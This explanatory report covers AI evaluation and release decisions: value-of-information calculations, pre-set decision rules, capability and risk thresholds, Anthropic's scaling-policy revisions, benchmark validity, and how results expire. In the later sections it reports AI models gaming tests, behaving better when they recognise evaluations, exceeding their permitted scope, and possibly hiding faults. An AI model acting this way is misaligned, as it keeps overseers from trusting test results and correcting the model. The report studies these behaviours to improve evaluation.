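A decision does not always require a precise score. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes ending an evaluation once its results are precise enough, which can save a lot of money because a single task in some agent benchmarks costs hundreds of dollars. But if an AI model is clearly far below a capability threshold, the developer could stop even sooner. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) comes closer to this approach by examining whether part of a benchmark supports the same choice between two agents as the whole benchmark does.

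For a deployed agent, the developer also has to decide how often to evaluate. Zhang and Esposito derive an approximate best interval between evaluations:

$$h^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of an evaluation, $q$ is how fast the agent's reliability drifts and $\kappa$ is how costly it is to act on an inaccurate estimate. If evaluations become four times as expensive, the firm should run them half as often. Zhang and Esposito had an estimate of $q$ for their interviewing agent but not of $c$ or $\kappa$, so they could not calculate the best interval between its evaluations.

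They also calculate the value of knowing which of two possible faults to repair. Suppose exactly one is real, both are equally likely, the real one will cost the firm 10 if left unrepaired, and each repair costs 1. If the firm has time for only one repair, knowing which fault is real is worth 5. If it has time for both, the information is worth only 1, because it just saves the firm an unnecessary repair.

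They also calculated what share of a drop in support tickets the evaluation programme as a whole would have to cause to cover its cost. The firm paid its reviewers $7,806 a month. In September 2026 it received 428 fewer interview-related support tickets than it would have if these had kept pace with technical tickets since May. Assuming each ticket costs $100 to handle, the programme pays for itself if it caused at least 18% of that reduction. Nobody can say whether it did, partly because the firm did not record which finding led to which repair.

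There is little evidence so far that calculating the value of information leads to better decisions about AI than a simple rule. In one set of simulations in *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), an organisation chose how often to audit work done with AI. When conditions were stable, a policy based on the expected value of sample information (EVSI) did slightly worse than always auditing 10%, with a net value of 0.834 against 0.848. When conditions shifted slowly, the EVSI policy did slightly better, at 0.676 against 0.662, but another adaptive policy did almost as well. These results suggest that a fixed rate may be good enough for routine checks.

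### When nobody agrees on the payoffs

No one can measure precisely how bad a severe harm would be, and the people affected may judge it far worse than the developer does. Any single figure for the value of an evaluation would therefore look more certain than it is.

The developer can instead work out how large a disagreement would have to be to matter. In the office agent example, releasing widely after at most one incident is the best rule for any payoff under B between about −52 and −700. Two managers who put the loss at 200 and 600 could therefore agree on the trial and on what to do afterwards. The starting odds may be harder to settle. Someone who gave hypothesis A a probability of only 0.1 would value the same trial at about 4 instead of 33, and would release widely only if there were no incidents.

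For rare harms, the amount of evidence needed depends much more on how often the harm occurs than on how bad it is. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many times people must try to provoke harmful output from an AI model, without once succeeding, for the results to favour one harm rate over another twice as high. Suppose a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as wrongly holding back, and the two rates are equally likely at the start. Her formula then requires 915 attempts if the higher rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. If a wrongful release were instead 1,000 times as bad, these numbers would rise by only about half.

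For the rarest harms, no affordable test of this kind could justify release, so such a test has no value for that decision. The developer would need a test that separates safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply. If a method of attack worked 90% of the time on an unsafe system and 10% of the time on a safe one, three independent failed attempts would be enough to justify release in the 100-to-1 case. If it worked equally often on both, the developer could not use the results to tell them apart.

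Some organisations may refuse to trade severe harm against revenue. They can set a limit on harm and calculate the value of information only for actions within it. In Srivastava's framework, no projected benefit can offset a failed risk check. One hypothetical design has the highest net value, about $2 million a year, but its expected losses are 11% over the limit, so the company cannot expand it as proposed. People then have less to dispute about the payoffs, although the organisation still has to agree on the limit.

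### Decisions that nobody has framed yet

Value-of-information formulas include only the decisions someone has written down. When Anthropic ran its hacking tests, it did not know that it would later search the transcripts for attacks on real organisations. An estimate based on the original decisions would have left out this use and so understated the transcripts' value.

In principle, the developer can also count an evaluation's expected value for later decisions. The 500-task trial is worth nothing for the release decision, but if there is a 10% chance that its records will settle a later choice where the answer is worth 40, that adds 4 to the trial's value. With many possible decisions, each affecting the next, the full calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

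As with budgeting for unknown problems, the records need a realistic chance of being useful. The argument is strongest for inexpensive additions to a test the developer already plans to run, such as keeping full transcripts.

Evaluations can also be worth more together than separately. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) discusses testing an AI model before and after the developer adds safeguards. Suppose the safeguarded model still agrees to help with dangerous requests. It may be safe to release anyway if the earlier tests found no dangerous capabilities, but if they found some, the developer needs to strengthen the safeguards first. A developer that valued each test alone might run neither, even though the two results together could change its decision.

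### Publication and accountability

A result that cannot change the developer's decision may still change someone else's. Suppose customers bear most of the damage from the office agent, so that a wide release is worth 30 to the developer even if B is true. The developer would release widely whatever the trial found, so the trial would be worth nothing to it. A regulator that counted everyone's losses would still put the payoff from a wide release under B at −150. If the regulator could limit the release, the trial would be worth 33 to it.

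Each decision-maker who will see the result and can act on it therefore needs a separate calculation. A developer that considers only its own payoffs will run too few evaluations of harms that fall on other people. It may also have reasons to avoid an unwelcome result. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager et al., 2025) lists conflicts of interest among the main difficulties when companies assess their own models.

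Publication can also affect what a developer does before the test. If the office agent's developer knew that the results would be public, it might take more care in building the agent. If this raised the probability of hypothesis A from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected payoff with the trial would rise from about 53 to 61, using the original payoffs. The EVSI formula omits this benefit because it treats the probabilities before the test as fixed. The effect could also be negative, for example if the developer chose easier tests because the results would be public.

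## Decision rules and thresholds set before the results

With the invented payoffs, the office agent's developer should release widely if a trial of 5,000 tasks produces at most one unauthorised action. Suppose the trial produces two, customers are waiting, and someone suggests that one incident shouldn't count because it involved an unusually messy shared folder. A *decision rule* is a statement, written before the results are known, of which action follows from which result. If the developer had written one, its staff would have debated whether such incidents count before anyone knew which answer would allow the release.

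### The parts of a complete rule

A complete rule covers six things. For the office agent, it might look like this:

| Part | Rule for the office agent |
|---|---|
| Measure | Unauthorised actions in the first 5,000 tasks of the limited release, whatever their cause |
| Level | At most one, or at least three |
| Action | Release widely after at most one; keep the release limited after three or more |
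| Person responsible | The head of safety |
| Deadline | Five working days after the last task; if nobody decides, the release stays limited |
| Unclear result | After exactly two, run another 5,000 tasks and release widely only if the total is at most three |

Without the extra tasks in the last row, a developer that held back after two incidents would wrongly hold back about 9% of the time if hypothesis A were true. The extra tasks reduce that to about 2%, while raising the chance of wrongly releasing under hypothesis B only from 4.0% to 4.4%. The developer would need them only about 8% of the time.

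The person who has to act on a decision rule should help write it. Reynolds and colleagues want the person with authority over a decision to help plan the monitoring programme, so that they can specify how precise the information must be and when they need it. For example, a manager who sets hunting rules in March can't use survey results that arrive in May.

A rule that relies on several tests also has to state how to combine their results. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) discusses OpenAI's assessment of how persuasive GPT-4o was. OpenAI had registered its thresholds in advance. The model's voice output scored as low risk and its text output scored slightly above the medium-risk threshold, and OpenAI rated the model medium for persuasion overall. Someone who averaged the two results might have rated it low.

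### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A decision rule can use a *capability threshold*, which is based on what an AI system can do, or a *risk threshold*, which is a level of estimated harm that someone has judged unacceptable given its likelihood and severity.

Other industries often use risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI company might similarly limit how much a system may increase the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

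Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle. These thresholds directly address what people care about, make it harder for managers to see an estimate first and then decide it is acceptable, and leave a company free to change its safeguards as it learns what works. However, nobody can yet reliably estimate how much a new AI model raises the chance of, say, a biological attack. A company also has a reason to produce a low estimate if it needs one to release its product.

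Capabilities are easier to measure, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using the two together:

1. The company decides how much risk is acceptable. This involves weighing harms against benefits, deciding how far the cost of safeguards should count and choosing how to treat uncertainty.
2. It sets out the causal path from an AI model's abilities to the harm, and estimates the level of ability at which the risk would become unacceptable. That level becomes the capability threshold.
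3. It bases its decisions mainly on whether the AI model has reached the capability threshold.

They would use risk estimates to inform decisions but not to determine them, at least until the estimates improve. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

The weakness of this approach is in the second step, because the same ability can become less dangerous as defences improve or more dangerous as more people gain access. A company that never revisits the causal path may enforce a threshold that no longer matches the risk.

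### What makes a threshold usable

Gekker and colleagues also prefer to rely on capability thresholds, and they list three properties a threshold needs:

- Evaluators can measure it without too much difficulty.
- It corresponds closely to the threat, so that someone can explain why an AI system at that level makes the harm more likely.
- Experts who look at the results will agree on whether the system has crossed it.

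Gekker and colleagues put most weight on agreement among experts, because if experts disagree after seeing the results, the person deciding on release has no clear answer. A threshold such as "high-school level" is usable only if experts can recognise that level. They also want tests to cover a margin around the threshold, so that evaluators can see when an AI system is approaching it.

Experts broadly support thresholds but agree much less on the details. In 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 379 specialists about 98 statements, and 166 took part (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has exceeded one. Most wanted companies to disclose publicly when that happens.

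Beyond disclosure, the experts did not agree on what a company should do after crossing a threshold, how to justify particular levels, or how many there should be. They were also divided over thresholds based on the computation used in training, which are easy to check but a poor guide to risk. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations. The survey didn't directly ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its questions may have implied that they are. Its results are therefore better evidence of how experts would design thresholds than of whether thresholds work.

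### Levels that prompt an investigation

Managers in South Africa's Kruger National Park use thresholds that, when crossed, can lead them to investigate before they decide on a remedy. For much of the twentieth century, the park's managers tried to keep it stable by culling animals, building dams to provide water and burning vegetation regularly. In the 1990s they accepted that ecosystems vary naturally, so they needed a way to tell when a change was large enough to worry about.

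*Strategic Adaptive Management for Transparency, Accountability and Learning* (Roux, Kingsford and Cockburn, 2025) describes *thresholds of potential concern*, which are usually upper and lower levels that mark the acceptable range of an indicator. Researchers, managers and local people set them using the evidence available at the time. When an indicator leaves its range, managers act or investigate further, and they revise the thresholds as they learn more.

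If a river's flow falls below its lower threshold, for example, farms upstream may be taking too much water, the year may be dry, or the threshold may be wrong. Because managers can respond first by investigating, they can set the threshold well short of the point of serious damage.

The office agent's developer could investigate if it sees any unauthorised action in the first 1,000 tasks. This would happen 63% of the time under hypothesis B and about 10% under hypothesis A. A 10% false alarm rate would be too high for a rule that ended the release, but it may be acceptable if the response is a day spent reading records. The developer could also set a lower threshold and investigate if incident reports suddenly stop, because users might have given up reporting incidents or the agent might have learnt to recognise the monitoring.

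The investigation needs its own deadline, or the developer could keep investigating and never act. Roux and colleagues have all worked with this method of park management, and their account covers more than 25 years of its use. But it is a case study, so it can't show whether parks with such thresholds do better than parks without them.

### How much evidence a rule needs

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that an agent acts without permission no more than once in 10,000 tasks. If the true rate is $p$ and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no incidents in $n$ tasks is

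$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

This chance falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. So if $n$ tasks produce no incidents, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no incidents would be less than 5%.

A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 tasks without an incident. After 5,000 such tasks, the bound is about 1 in 1,700, which is low enough to count against hypothesis B but not low enough to establish hypothesis A. If users report only half of all incidents, the developer needs about 60,000 tasks without a report to reach the 1 in 10,000 bound.

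This is a demanding standard. An agent with a true incident rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without an incident, and even an agent ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. The regulator could allow one incident, but the developer would then need about 47,000 tasks to establish the same bound.

Engineers cannot establish the aviation limit by test flights alone, because by the same arithmetic they would need about three billion flight-hours without a failure. They must also rely on analysis of how components fail and on backup systems. An AI developer with a very low risk threshold has the same problem but understands much less about how its product works.

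**Stopping early.** A developer can undermine a sound rule by choosing when to stop counting. Suppose the office agent completes its first 1,000 tasks without an incident, and the developer decides that it has seen enough. Under hypothesis B, the chance of a clean first 1,000 is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

The developer would therefore wrongly pass hypothesis B 37% of the time, compared with about 4% under the full rule. Like a manager who waits for a statistically significant decline, it would treat a small amount of data as good news.

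Restarting the count can be even worse. Suppose the developer adjusts the agent's instructions after every batch of 1,000 tasks that contains an incident, then starts again. If the adjustments make no difference and hypothesis B is true, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the first five batches will have no incidents.

Stopping early because of bad results does not cause this problem. Under the office agent's rule, a third incident in the first 5,000 tasks already means that the release stays limited, so the developer can end the trial there and spare other customers further incidents. If it also wants to be able to stop early for good results, it should write down beforehand when it will look at the data and how strong the evidence must be each time.

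### Agreeing in advance how a product may change

Medical regulators have a formal way to set rules for AI products that will change. In the United States, a company normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for software that its maker could improve by retraining it on new data. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the product, and the agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

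The plan describes the changes the company intends to make and assesses their benefits and risks. It also sets out how the company will develop and test each change, including the data it will use and the performance the new version must achieve. Under the plan, the company can introduce any of these changes without a new application, but only if the new version passes the tests.

Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining for a new make of scanner if the new version detects at least as many strokes as the old one on scans not used in training. The FDA and the company would have agreed on the measure, the threshold and the resulting action before the new version existed.

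These plans apply only while the product keeps its approved purpose, so the stroke software could not start diagnosing tumours under the same plan. That restriction suits a narrow medical product better than a general-purpose AI model, whose new abilities may surprise its developer. A similar plan for the office agent might cover new versions that do the same tasks with the same access, but require a new decision before the agent could send payments.

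### Binding rules or judgement

People who favour binding rules worry that developers will interpret results in whatever way suits them. By the time an evaluation ends, the developer has usually spent a lot of money on the AI model and may have promised customers a release date. Almost any result leaves some room for interpretation, and the people interpreting it often want to release the model. A public rule makes it harder for them to explain away a bad result, and staff can see from it which safeguards they must finish before release.

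The argument for judgement is that rules go out of date. Tests stop distinguishing between newer AI models, attackers change their methods, and better safeguards become available. A developer that follows an old rule exactly might block a safe system or approve a dangerous one. Strict rules can also discourage people from admitting that a threshold has been reached when admitting it would be very expensive.

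Anthropic has had both problems. It was the first company to publish such a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and revised it eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. The first version required stricter safeguards for any AI model that reached a capability threshold, and committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying in advance which tests would decide whether an AI model had reached a threshold. Its staff instead had to argue that the model was far enough from it. According to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

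Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six after finding that the shorter deadline led teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests. It also disclosed that its most recent evaluations had finished three days late.

### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it dropped the commitment to pause in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two tiers for chemical and biological weapons show the difference.

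| | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The AI system significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | The AI system significantly helps, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
| What Anthropic will do | Maintain or improve its current protections, including filters that block dangerous content and security against theft | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the worst threats |
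| What it recommends for the industry | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |

Anthropic's policy contains some parts of a complete decision rule. The chief executive and a designated "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision. If they justify going ahead largely by comparing Anthropic's risks with those of other developers, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish a report on its overall risks every three to six months.

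The measure is much less clear. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Experts could easily disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps someone, so these thresholds may not meet Gekker and colleagues' requirement that experts agree on the answer.

Anthropic still commits to delay in some cases, depending on its competitors. These commitments apply to AI models that could greatly accelerate research, for example by fitting two years of AI progress into one year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can strongly argue that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the relevant competitors can make that argument for their own models, Anthropic will delay until its safeguards are at least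 as good as theirs.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic said its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and newer models were available by the time such studies finished.

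Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments moved slowly and gave more attention to competition and economic growth. One company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

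Its main argument is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones may set the pace, and the careful one may lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable systems. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

These reasons affect different parts of a decision rule. Ambiguity concerns the measure and the level, and Anthropic could already handle it by applying the stricter safeguards when it couldn't tell whether an AI model had crossed the threshold. The argument about competitors is about the action. Even with a perfect test, Anthropic would still have to decide whether pausing when its competitors didn't would do more good than harm.

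### The critics' reasons

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund argue that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release AI models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was serious. Anthropic could now report that a model's risk is unacceptably high and release it anyway, which they expect would attract much less attention than a pause. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

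Williams and Freund's overall view is more favourable than these objections suggest. The old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections, and Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would pause. They would rather Anthropic be honest about its limits than make a promise it was unlikely to keep. They also point out that version 3.0 did not reduce any existing safeguards.

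Other critics object to how Anthropic presented the earlier promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, notes that the company could always revise the policy. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A commenter on his post wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

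The dispute continued into the autumn. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes how Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, cited version 3.0 as a reason to doubt the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with a list of costly decisions it had made, including delaying Mythos and filtering biological content very strictly. Those decisions are evidence that a company can show restraint without a fixed commitment to pause, but they are weaker evidence of what it will do next time, which is what outsiders are supposed to learn from a commitment.

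### Thresholds that keep moving

Anthropic has continued to revise its thresholds. Since May 2026, its threshold for novel weapons has required that a model be able to replace the scarce expertise that now limits their development. With the model's help, a well-resourced team would have to be able to do work that otherwise requires one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This is more specific than "significantly help", and Anthropic says it matches the threat better. It also looks harder to reach, since a model could help a team a great deal without replacing the specialist.

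Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". In November it told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

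The two statements are compatible because the July wording covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. Acting on a forecast gives the company more time to prepare, but a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result.

Anthropic also slowed its development of new AI models that month. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that a six-week delay will last until January, when the company will review it. Amodei said that the decision was not a response to any known or suspected incident, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress. The review has a date, but the company will judge for itself whether it has made enough progress.

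## Applying a result to a later model or a different setting

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes expected progress, so the company has to judge future models partly from tests of present ones. People similarly rely on most evaluation results for versions of a system and set-ups other than the ones the developer tested.

Suppose a developer wants to use its office agent's tested rate of 1 unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks to decide whether to offer next year's agent to hospitals. For the rate to support that decision, the test has to measure how readily the agent oversteps, and not just how rarely the test tasks gave it a chance to. The rate also has to hold when customers set the tasks, and next year's agent has to behave like this one.

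*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about what the designers want to measure. *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions, including in real use and for later AI models. Real use and later models need different checks, because a result can be right about today's customers and still go out of date within months.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

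Most AI benchmarks do little to help users judge construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it was built to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

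One of the review's examples is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well an AI model calculates with larger numbers. The review counts good and bad practices but does not estimate how inaccurate the scores are. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

Developers have widely used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects, to show progress in coding. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's later audit of 138 problems that one of its AI models had not consistently solved. At least six engineers checked each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the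 138. In one case, the automatic check required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. An AI model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could look like slowing progress, but the models were running out of problems they could fairly solve.

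OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, evidently from training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes that revealed the missing requirement. Because leaked answers raise scores while faulty checks lower them, neither a flat score nor a rising one is good evidence about coding ability. OpenAI has stopped reporting the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

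### The same AI model in two set-ups

Even a sound test can give a result that doesn't carry over to real use. METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to use without further work, for reasons such as missing documentation. The study was small and the model is now old, but the same gap could exist wherever an automatic check covers only part of what users need.

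The software around an AI model can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same AI model:

- **62.7%** with the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write.
- **99.9%** with a set-up that uses OpenAI's own features for keeping the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations.

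With OpenAI's features, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result without them. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a large gain of this kind for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many reports nevertheless compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the standard set-up, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

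The right set-up depends on the decision. Someone comparing developers needs results from the standard set-up. A business that will use Astra with OpenAI's features needs results with those features, preferably on its own tasks. If the concern is misuse, evaluators should use the strongest set-up an attacker could build. ARC Prize now plans to report both results with clear labels. It also warns that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, so a score near 100% does not establish how well Astra would do elsewhere.

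### AI models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well be better at this.

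Recognising a test does no harm to the result unless it changes what the model does. Suppose the office agent recognises a fraction $q$ of the test's openings to overstep and always behaves well when it does. If its true rate of unauthorised actions is $r$, the test will show

$$r_{\text{test}} = (1-q)\,r$$

The tenfold gap in hypothesis B would require $q = 0.9$. If the next agent recognised 95% of the openings instead of 90%, its tested rate would be half the old agent's, even if the two behaved the same in use. The developer would probably report the drop as an improvement.

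Anthropic has measured an effect of this kind directly. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary with long extracts from the company's August report, describes an experimental version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to seek reward. It cheated often on a set of programming tasks, but significantly less when the instructions presented them as a test for cheating. It often explained that the test called for not cheating. The instructions hardly changed the behaviour of the version from before this training. An estimate of $q$ for one AI model may therefore be useless for the next, even when the two differ only in some extra training.

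Evaluators can use this method by giving the agent the same task with and without signs of a test and comparing its behaviour. A large difference means that they should not rely on the rate measured in the test. A small difference is less conclusive, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

Very good results from a later model can be hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have learnt to hide its faults. METR, which evaluated Sol in June 2026 and saw it reason about the test environment, had already raised the second possibility. It was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, and said it could become more worried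 if later models showed far fewer faults.

Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz replies that it undermines them much more when the model really is dangerous. His argument is stronger for good results, because a dangerous model that recognises the test would pass it just as a safe one would. Developers therefore need other evidence, such as monitoring of real use, though Claude Mythos 5 described its surroundings as a simulation even during a real attack.

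### How a result expires

METR measures an AI model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Suppose a model measures $M$ and the threshold for stricter safeguards is $T$. If the best models' measured ability doubles every $d$ months, it will have grown by a factor of $2^{t/d}$ after $t$ months. The result therefore covers the next $t$ months only if

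$$\frac{T}{M} \geq 2^{t/d}$$

If the doubling time is four months, a result that has to last six months needs a threshold about 2.8 times the measurement. The table gives the factor for other cases.

| Doubling time | To cover 3 months | To cover 6 months | To cover 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

The four-month doubling time appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which gives the earlier doubling time as seven months. Other estimates are shorter. In January 2026, METR noted that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which implies a doubling every three and a half months. The same month, it released an enlarged set of tasks and estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but warned that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included. A cautious developer should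 use three months, which raises the margin needed for the same half-year from 2.8 to 4.

The formula also gives an expiry date. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If a regulator had set the threshold at 40 hours, a figure invented for this example, the result would have lasted

$$t = d \log_2 \frac{T}{M} = 4 \times \log_2 \frac{40}{12} \approx 7 \text{ months}$$

With a doubling time of three months it would have lasted five, and with seven months it would have lasted a year.

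A factor-of-two error in measuring $M$ moves the expiry date by one doubling time. According to METR's March 2026 post on its methods, the choice of tasks alone often creates that much uncertainty in either direction. The 12-hour result could therefore expire after about three months or about eleven.

METR wrote the post after correcting a mistake in how it estimates time horizons. It fits a curve that shows how an AI model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and an unwanted term in the calculation had made all the curves too shallow. Removing the term lowered the estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%. In the example above, a 20% reduction would add a little over a month to the life of the result.

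Other choices mattered more. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because this removed five research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. When METR instead counted the model's occasional failures on very short tasks as successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. This change improved the model's record but lowered the estimate because the failures had made the curve too shallow. METR also had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

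The choice of a 50% success rate matters too. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6's time horizon was only a little over an hour. This shorter horizon is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with routine work. For an attacker who can try repeatedly, even a 50% threshold may be too strict.

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three estimates that no one could reconcile. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

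| How METR scored attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Months until a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About 7 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Already passed |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Already passed |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which equals about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR considers none of the estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

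A decision rule that uses such a test should specify in advance how to count cheating. The standard method, counting it as failure, makes sense if the real task would leave no room to cheat. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly, so this method could make a capable model look safe. If the threshold concerns hacking, extracting hidden code is evidence of hacking ability.

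### Conditions as well as dates

The expiry formula assumes steady growth, but AI capability rises in steps as new models are released. Anthropic's jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview was much larger than usual, and a single release like that could use up a margin based on the average trend. The formula also needs a measure that can keep doubling, so it doesn't work for success rates, which can't exceed 100%. METR's trend comes from software tasks, and the ability to help with biological weapons may grow at a quite different rate.

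A developer can also state the conditions under which a result applies to a later model. Anthropic based the argument in its pilot risk report (2025) mainly on Claude Opus 4 and stated that the argument would also cover a later model with similar capabilities and risks. It left out most evidence from after Opus 4's release so that the analysis could apply to a new model that had no such evidence yet. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

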